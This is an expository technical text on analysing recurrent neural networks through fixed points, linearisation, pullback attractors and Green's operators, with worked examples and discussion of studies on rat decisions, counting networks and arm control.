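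The measurement should also use the full state space, because a fixed point that seems to lie on a trajectory in a two-dimensional plot may be far from it in the other dimensions. Driscoll and colleagues tracked how far a fixed point moved between interpolated inputs, and they measured movement inside and outside the plotted dimensions separately. An average over all time steps can also mislead, because the excursions that follow words such as "not" last only a few steps and hardly affect the average distance from the line attractor.

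The number of fixed points of each kind that a search finds doesn't show how much the network uses them. Kim and colleagues trained 100-unit networks to store three continuous values. In the gated networks, most of the fixed points had a slowest mode that hardly grew or decayed, as a continuous memory requires. In the ungated networks, many fixed points were clearly stable, and they suggest that these networks may use both kinds. Their comparison counts every fixed point once, whether it is the closest one to thousands of task states or to only one. Weighting each point by the number of task states closest to it would better show how much of the task takes place around each kind.

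### The nearest fixed point may not be the destination

Running the network forward can show that a state does not settle at the nearest stable point, as a prediction based on distance would assume. With its input at 0.5, the self-exciting unit has stable points at −1.10 and 2.47 and an unstable one at −0.67. A state at 0 is closer to the lower stable point, but it moves up to 2.47 because it is above the unstable point.

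Driscoll and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring distance at the end of the task period, when the state has had time to approach a stable fixed point. This works for claims about memories and resting states, but for a claim about a decision, the relevant fixed point may be the unstable one that separates the outcomes, as in their comparison of the two category tasks.

The run should use the real duration because a longer run may reach a fixed point that the network never reaches in a trial, and a shorter one may stop while the state is still passing through a slow region. If the duration varies between trials, the analyst can run the network for the shortest and longest durations and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

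### How good is a 10% error?

For the one-step check, the analyst predicts each state from the one before it:

$$\hat{h}_t = h^* + J^{\text{rec}}(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}(x_t - x^*)$$

The error of around 10% that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found for their sentiment network is relative to the size of the next state, $\lVert h_t \rVert$. This makes the result hard to judge, because a state that moves slowly is easy to predict. If the state has a length of 10 and moves by 0.5 per step, a prediction that is off by 1 has an error of 10%, but predicting no change would have an error of 5%.

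Dividing by the actual movement gives a stricter measure:

$$e_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Predicting no change always gives $e_t = 1$, so the linearisation is useful only where $e_t$ is clearly below 1. In the example above, $e_t$ is 2. The linearisation may do much better on the sentiment network, but we can't tell from the 10% figure alone.

Predicting many steps ahead is a harder test. The linearised sentiment network classified reviews much less accurately than the original, yet a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. They infer that the linearised network failed because small errors accumulated over a review, since a linear system can do most of the task. A poor long-range prediction therefore doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, but evidence for the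 mechanism has to come from other tests.

### Masking what rats' brains don't visit

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, applied masking to a model of neural activity. Their rats heard randomly timed clicks from the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second and had to turn to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and striatum. They then fitted a model in which a variable $z$, usually with two dimensions, summarises the decision and moves according to

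$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(z, u) + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ indicates a left click, a right click or no click. A neural network represents $F$, so the model doesn't assume a line attractor or any other arrangement in advance.

To find the region that $z$ visits, Luo and colleagues simulated 5,000 one-second trajectories from the fitted model and plotted the flow only where at least 50 of them (1%) had passed. This masking is even more important here than in a trained network, where $F$ is known exactly everywhere and an unvisited region is merely unused. When a model is fitted to recordings, few or no data constrain $F$ outside the visited region, so an attractor there may not exist in the brain.

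A mask has the same weakness as a distance cutoff. In the sine-wave generator, it would hide the fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. It is best to mask the flow but test any fixed point that lies outside the visited region before discarding it.

### Separating the input's push from the network's own motion

Even within the visited region, the frozen-input system may contribute little to the motion. Luo and colleagues measured its contribution by splitting $F$ into an autonomous part, $F(z, 0)$, which is the motion without a click, and an input part, $F(z, u) - F(z, 0)$, which is what a click adds. Zero input occurs in this task because the clicks are brief and separated by gaps, so one can observe the autonomous motion during the gaps and the effect of input in the moments after clicks.

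A click pushes $z$ strongly but only briefly, so comparing a single click with the autonomous motion would exaggerate the input's role. Luo and colleagues therefore weighted each click's effect by how often that click occurs when $z$ is in a given place. The average motion at $z$ is then

$$F(z,0) + p(\text{left}\mid z)\,[F(z,\text{left}) - F(z,0)] + p(\text{right}\mid z)\,[F(z,\text{right}) - F(z,0)]$$

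where $F(z,\text{left})$ and $F(z,\text{right})$ are the motion during a left and a right click. The probabilities depend on $z$ because trials with many left clicks tend to take $z$ to a different place from trials with many right clicks. To estimate them, Luo and colleagues divided the space into small bins and counted how many of the simulated states in each bin coincided with each kind of click.

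Early in a trial, the input part was larger. Near the starting point, the autonomous motion was slow in both dimensions, and the clicks drove $z$ along a nearly straight path. Later, the autonomous part became larger and carried $z$ almost at right angles to that path. Luo and colleagues found this change consistently across rats and sessions. A plot of the zero-input flow would therefore explain the late part of a decision well but the early part poorly, even though moments of zero input occur throughout.

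The split is also evidence against a line attractor in these recordings. A line attractor would pull $z$ back towards the line from the beginning, so the autonomous motion would be slow along only one dimension. Luo and colleagues fitted a version of the model restricted to line attractors and pairs of stable states, and it matched the average neural responses less well across the 27 sessions they compared.

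They proposed that the rat commits to a choice when the motion changes from input-driven to autonomous. If so, clicks after that moment shouldn't affect the choice. To test this, they used a simpler model to estimate when the rat committed in each trial. In this model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, after which the neurons represent it differently. They could identify a commitment time in about 35% of trials, and it varied widely from trial to trial.

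Clicks before the estimated time of commitment influenced the rats' choice, and the influence dropped abruptly to zero afterwards. The estimates depend partly on the clicks, and this may exaggerate the influence of clicks just before commitment. The lack of influence afterwards is stronger evidence, because the rats were still hearing clicks that could have changed their choice.

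## What can be done when the input never holds still?

In the gaps between clicks, Luo and colleagues could observe how the state moves without input. A moving image or sensory feedback from one's own arm has no such gaps and seldom repeats a value. An analyst can still take the input's value at successive instants, hold the input constant at each value, and find the fixed points. But these fixed points show where the state is only if the state settles faster than the input changes.

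### A state that lags behind

Take a single unit driven by a sine wave:

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sin(\omega t)$$

If the input froze at time $t$, the state would settle at $h^* = \sin(\omega t)$. The fixed point therefore swings between −1 and 1, and the state chases it. Once the effect of the starting state has died away, the solution is

$$h(t) = \frac{\sin(\omega t - \varphi)}{\sqrt{1+(\omega\tau)^2}}, \qquad \varphi = \arctan(\omega\tau)$$

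The state follows a sine wave of the same frequency as the input, but with a smaller amplitude and a delay. The product $\omega\tau$ is the ratio of the unit's settling time to the time the input takes to change.

| $\omega\tau$ | Amplitude of the state | Lag | Largest distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 84° | 0.995 |

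At 0.1, the moving fixed point describes the state well. At 10, the state hardly moves, and the fixed point is furthest from the centre when the state is almost exactly at the centre. As with the leaky integrator, the frozen-input system still gives the correct velocity at every instant.

A larger network has many settling times, and its slowest modes lag furthest behind a moving fixed point. Suppose the input to the leaky integrator $h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ rises by 0.001 per step. Its fixed point, $100x$, then moves by 0.1 per step, and the state eventually trails it by 9.9, or 99 steps. In general, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 trails by $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which is 1 step for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. Fixed points computed with the input frozen at successive values are therefore least reliable for the modes that give a network its memory.

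Near a bifurcation, the state falls behind the stable point even when the input changes very slowly. As the input approaches the value at which the point vanishes, an eigenvalue of the point approaches 1 and the settling time grows without limit. After the point vanishes, the state has to travel to another one.

### Following the fixed points of a driven network

Nikiforou, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks*, applied this idea to untrained networks with random connections. Every neuron received the same sine wave through its own random weight. They varied the ratio $\rho$, which is the $\omega\tau$ of the single unit.

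Their networks have no biases, so $h = 0$ is a fixed point at zero input. From there they changed the input in steps of 0.01, up to 1 and down to −1, and started each fixed-point search from the previous solution. In networks of 200 neurons with a gain (overall connection strength) of 0.9, the fixed point moved smoothly along a curve and stayed stable throughout. The state remained close to the moving point when $\rho$ was low, but the distance between them grew rapidly as $\rho$ rose.

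The results for high $\rho$ need more caution. In the plots, the trajectories widen until $\rho$ is about 30, where the amplitude of the single unit would be only 0.03. Nikiforou and colleagues raised $\rho$ by slowing the neurons without lengthening the simulation. At $\rho = 30$ a neuron's time constant is 300 simulation steps, so the slowest modes of a network with gain 0.9 need around 3,000 steps to decay, but the analysis discarded only the first 1,500. Some of the widening may therefore be left over from the strong pulse that began each run.

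When the gain is above 1, the input also changes the type of fixed point. For these networks, Nikiforou and colleagues ran 50 searches from random states at each input value, because following a single curve could miss other fixed points. Strong inputs, positive or negative, gave stable points. Inputs near zero gave saddles, and the range of inputs with saddles widened as the gain increased. The sine wave therefore moves the network into and out of an unstable regime twice per cycle. Yet at low $\rho$, the activity of an 800-neuron network with a gain of 1.5 followed a simple periodic orbit. Because a sine wave averages zero, an analyst who fixed the input at its average would have found only the unstable regime.

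### A map of the conditions a trial passes through

Sometimes more than one quantity changes during a trial. In *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling…* (Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues, 2025), people watched a picture of one object, such as a plane, gradually turn into another, such as a shark. Their pupils were widest around when they began to see the second object. Pupil size is an indirect sign of noradrenaline release, which may make neurons respond more steeply to their inputs.

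The researchers trained 50 networks on a similar task. Over one second, the evidence for one category falls from 1 to 0 while the evidence for the other rises from 0 to 1, and the network reports which is larger. After training, they let the gain (the steepness of the units' activation function) rise whenever the output was uncertain. Each trial can be plotted as a path in a plane, with the gain on one axis and the difference between the inputs on the other.

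Wainstein and colleagues mapped the attractors over the part of this plane that the networks visit. For each combination of gain and input, they held both constant and ran the network without noise from 100 random states for 10 seconds. They recorded how many runs settled and how long this took. (They measured settling by the summed change in firing rates. Anyone copying the method should sum absolute changes, because a rise in one group of units can cancel a fall in another.)

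The networks settled quickly at every gain when the evidence clearly favoured one category, but when it was ambiguous, their activity oscillated and many runs did not settle in time. At high gain, these oscillations were large and replaced the fixed points. A trial with a strong rise in gain therefore starts near one fixed point, passes through an oscillating regime, and ends near another fixed point.

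The runs lasted ten times as long as a trial, so the map alone doesn't show what the oscillation does in the time available. Wainstein and colleagues checked this by starting networks in the oscillating regime with the first category's units active. The second category's units took over after about 219 milliseconds on average. In a real trial, the difference between the inputs changes by about a fifth of its range in that time, so the oscillation probably acts as a single push rather than a repeating cycle. Results from complete trials fit this account. Networks switched earlier when uncertainty raised the gain more, and removing the inhibitory units that suppress the initially dominant group made them switch much later.

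### One map per symbol

Text input jumps from one word to the next, so the analyst can't follow a fixed point through small changes of input. If there are only a few possible inputs, the analyst can instead treat each one as a separate map from states to states. For two symbols, $a$ and $b$, the maps are $F_a(h) = F(h,a)$ and $F_b(h) = F(h,b)$, and the network processes a string by applying the map for each symbol in order.

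*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) uses dynamical systems theory to explain how a small network keeps count of the symbols it has read. An earlier technical report, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), describes the mechanism in networks with two hidden units. The networks read strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's and predict the next symbol. The first b is unpredictable, but the networks should predict every later b and then the end of the string. The training strings had up to 11 of each letter, and one network went on to handle strings with 16.

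In that network, the map for "a" has a stable fixed point, where the largest eigenvalue is −0.71, and the map for "b" has a saddle, where it is −1.46. Each "a" shrinks the state's distance from the stable point to 71% of what it was and moves the state to the opposite side, so the distance encodes the number of a's. The first "b" moves the state near the saddle, close to the line along which the saddle attracts. Each "b" then multiplies the state's small distance from that line by about 1.46. After as many b's as a's, this distance is large enough for the state to cross the boundary where the network predicts the end.

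The network can keep count only because its two eigenvalues are nearly reciprocals, so each "b" undoes one "a". Their product is 1.03, and over 16 pairs the error accumulates to a factor of 1.66. A second network, with eigenvalues of −0.64 and −1.54, counted up to 25 of each letter, by which point its error is a factor of 0.58. In both networks, the accumulated error is slightly larger than the change produced by a single "b", so the linear approximation predicts a miscount at about the length where each network failed. Two networks whose eigenvalues were not near reciprocals counted only up to 7 and 8.

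The network holds the count in its state's distance from the stable point for "a", not in either fixed point itself. A state exactly at the stable point has lost the count. An analyst who held the input constant at the average of the two symbols would miss the mechanism entirely, because it depends on the difference between the two symbols' maps. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends the analysis to tasks in which networks also copy and store counts.

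### A picture for every choice and reward

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used the same approach to study how animals and people learn from rewards. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is rewarded more often, and the better option changes without warning. The researchers trained networks to predict the monkey's next choice. The input at each step is the previous choice and whether it was rewarded, so there are four possible inputs.

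The log odds of choosing the first option describe the whole state of a single-unit network. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in the log odds against their current value, with one curve per input. A fixed point for an input is where its curve crosses zero. For one monkey, unrewarded choices moved the state towards indifference, whichever option the monkey had chosen. Rewards moved it towards a preference for the rewarded option. The curves were bent, so the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference, which standard models of the task don't allow for.

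To summarise such plots, they divide each input's fixed point by the largest one. The result, called a preference setpoint, is the preference an animal would reach if the same input kept recurring. Some inputs rarely repeat for long. In a second task, each choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other. If the rare outcome happens 20% of the time, the probability of five in a row is 0.03%. The setpoint is still useful because, in a one-unit network, it also shows which way a single input moves the preference. For rats in this task, a reward after a rare outcome had a setpoint near indifference.

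Two-unit networks need a plane of arrows for each input. In one such network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than decaying to zero as in standard models. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard learning model, it predicted nearly as well as the network. This is better evidence for the drift than the arrows alone, because it tests the rule on the monkey's choices.

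The approach becomes hard to use with many inputs or units. A task with four options and rewards from 0 to 100 has too many possible inputs to draw a map for each. Ji-An and colleagues instead fitted a linear equation that predicts each one-step change from the current preferences and the reward. The equation covers any number of inputs, but it averages over the bends that revealed the changing learning rate. A vocabulary of thousands of words, as in the sentiment networks, would be even harder to handle.

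### When symbols alternate

The fixed points of a symbol's map describe what happens when that symbol repeats. They can mislead when symbols alternate. Suppose two symbols share a fixed point, with the recurrent Jacobians

$$J_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so the shared point is stable under either symbol alone. But the product $J_aJ_b$ has an eigenvalue of about 4.5, so if the symbols alternate, a small deviation grows more than fourfold with every pair and the point is unstable.

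When the input repeats a pattern, the analyst can search for fixed points of the map that applies the whole pattern once. For example, if the input to the unit $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ alternates between 0 and 1, applying the 0 step and then the 1 step gives $h \mapsto 0.25\,h + 1$. This map has a fixed point at 4/3, which is one of the two values the state alternates between. However, the number of possible patterns grows quickly with length, and ten symbols already give 1,000 patterns of length three.

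How long each symbol repeats also affects how many memories survive. In *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, Ashwin and Ceni (2023) study systems that switch between a finite set of maps, each with its own stable points. The echo index is the number of different responses that remain stable under the same input sequence, and it depends crucially on the minimum and maximum number of times each map repeats in a row. It equals the number of attractors in the input-free system when inputs are weak, is one when they are strong, and depends on the details of the sequence in between.

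### A state for every input history

A pullback attractor needs no repetition and no held input, because its definition uses the entire input history. In a network that forgets its starting state, it works like this. Start the unit $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ at some state $k$ steps ago. Its present state is

$$h_0 = 0.5^k h_{-k} + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} 0.5^j x_{-j}$$

Two starting states that were 100 apart ten steps ago now differ by only 0.1. As the start recedes into the past, its term vanishes, and what remains is a single state that depends only on the inputs:

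$$h_0 = x_0 + 0.5\,x_{-1} + 0.25\,x_{-2} + \dots$$

This state is the pullback attractor at time 0. Under a constant input it equals $2x$, the ordinary fixed point. Under the alternating input it equals 4/3 after a 1 and 2/3 after a 0. An input that never repeats gives a different state at every step, but each input history still determines exactly one state.

*On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* proves that this holds for any network whose update shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, whatever the input. A network has the echo state property if each input history determines a single trajectory. *Echoes of the Past* (2025) shows that the states determined by the input history attract the network's trajectories, and relates forward and pullback attraction to two versions of the requirement that a network forget its starting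 state.

A network that stores a bit between inputs can't have this property, since it must be able to keep two states apart. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* gives a one-unit example:

$$h_t = \tanh(1.01\,h_{t-1} + w u_t)$$

with inputs $u_t$ between −1 and 1. Without input, the unit has stable points near −0.17 and 0.17. If $w$ is below about 0.00066, no sequence of inputs can push the state from one side to the other, and two responses survive. In a simulation with $w = 0.0006$ the paper finds both, while stronger inputs can merge them into one. The practical version of this test is to replay the same real input sequence from many starting states and count the trajectories that remain distinct.

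A network with the echo state property has one state per input history, so its pullback attractor is the path it follows once the effect of its initial state has died out. This path doesn't show which features of the history matter or why it leads to the right answer, so the analyst loses a picture of the computation. Still, if the input to such a network comes from a smooth system with three variables, the states it visits form a set of dimension at most three, however many units it has. With arbitrary inputs, the set may have as many dimensions as the network has units.

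Slow memory also limits the method. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, the effect of the starting state takes about 460 steps to fade to 1% of its initial size, so in a short trial the network stays as far from its pullback attractor as from a fixed point.

### Following a disturbance through time

Another approach keeps the trajectory that the network actually follows and asks what a small disturbance would do to it. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, computes the recurrent Jacobian $J_t$ at every step, using the state and input of that step. To first order, a small push at time $s$ changes the state at a later time $t$ by the push multiplied by

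$$P_{t,s} = J_{t-1}J_{t-2}\cdots J_s$$

The Green's operator is the collection of these matrices for all pairs of times. When the input is frozen and the system is at its fixed point, every $J$ is the same, so the product is a power of the recurrent Jacobian.

The two-unit negation network shows what the changing Jacobians add. Its memory unit $m$ rises after "not", and the total responds to the sentiment $v_t$ of the next words through the factor $1 - 2m$. If $m$ is raised by 0.1 just before the words "the good", the increase has decayed to 0.08 after "the", so "good" adds 0.16 less to the total than it would have. If the words are "the bad", the total ends up 0.16 higher. If all the words are neutral, the total doesn't change. The Jacobian at zero input predicts no effect on the total in any of these cases. The product of Jacobians along the trajectory predicts all three correctly, because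 it includes the Jacobian at "good" or "bad", where a change in $m$ affects the total.

Hazelden applied the operator to a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks of Driscoll and colleagues. Before training, disturbances had little effect beyond the next few steps. After training, long-range effects made up 35% of the total response in MemoryPro, which requires a memory through a delay, and less than 2% in ReactPro, which requires an immediate response. Hazelden could therefore detect that the network had learned to carry information across the delay without searching for the ring attractor.

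The operator had less of an advantage at finding tasks that share a computation. Hazelden scored how well several measures separate pairs of task conditions that share a known computation from pairs that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity of the operators scored 0.92 and similarity of the activity patterns 0.85, but an existing measure based on how much each unit's activity varies in each task scored 0.94. Shuffling the labels while preserving the task periods still gave 0.81, which means that much of the score reflects the timing of the tasks. These tasks also have piecewise-constant inputs, for which fixed points already work well. The operator doesn't require such inputs, but it hasn't yet been shown to be useful for inputs that keep changing.

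The operator is also much harder to interpret than a list of fixed points. For 256 units and 100 time steps, the full operator has over 650 million entries. Hazelden computes its effect on chosen disturbances without storing it, and reduces the result to a table of tasks or of times. Each reduction discards information. For example, two of the category-memory tasks amplify disturbances by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions, and a summary of sizes alone would omit that difference. The operator also describes only small disturbances around one trajectory, so the analyst can't use it to predict where a large disturbance would send the state.

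### When the network changes its own input

All these methods treat the input as given, but in the arm-reaching task of *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, the input depends on what the network does. The network controls a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles and must move the hand to random targets, correcting for occasional bumps. It receives the target, a go signal, the position of the hand, and the length and velocity of each muscle. Each command moves the arm, which changes the feedback that shapes the next command. The paper describes direct interpretation of these dynamics as very difficult.

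A minimal controller shows what goes wrong when the feedback is frozen. Let $h$ be the command, $p$ the position of the hand and $g$ the target:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + (g - p_{t-1}), \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + 0.2\,h_{t-1}$$

If we hold the position constant, the command has a stable fixed point at $2(g - p)$. This fixed point describes a controller that keeps pushing an arm that doesn't move. In the real loop, the push moves the hand, so the only resting state is $h = 0$ with the hand on the target.

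The frozen system also mispredicts the motion. It has a single eigenvalue of 0.5, so the command approaches its fixed point steadily. The complete loop has eigenvalues $0.75 \pm 0.37i$, so the hand overshoots and spirals in on the target. Neither the controller nor the arm would produce this oscillation alone.

This matters for the one pattern that the benchmark paper did find. When the hand was bumped left or right during a reach, the network's activity rotated in a plane of chest muscle activation and sideways hand position. The rotation varied smoothly with the size and direction of the bump, and the paper compares this to a feedback controller. The plot can't show whether the rotation comes from the network's recurrent connections or from the loop through the arm. The paper raises a similar doubt about models fitted to the network's activity, whose complexity may come largely from the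 inputs.

Replaying recorded feedback from a different starting state, as in the test for several responses, doesn't help either. The network would send different commands from that state, but the recorded feedback would still reflect the original movement. The perturbation-response operator has the same problem if it includes only the network's Jacobians, because it then omits any effect that passes through a muscle and returns as feedback.

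An analyst with access to the simulator can avoid the problem by treating the network and the arm as one system, whose state combines $h$ with the arm's positions and velocities. Between bumps, the only inputs to this system are the target and the go signal. Both are constant once the go signal has arrived and the target stays fixed, so the joint system can then have fixed points in the ordinary sense. These describe the arm at rest on the target, and their eigenvalues describe how the loop corrects a small bump near that state. A long reach passes through states far from it, so an analyst may learn little about the reach from the fixed points alone.
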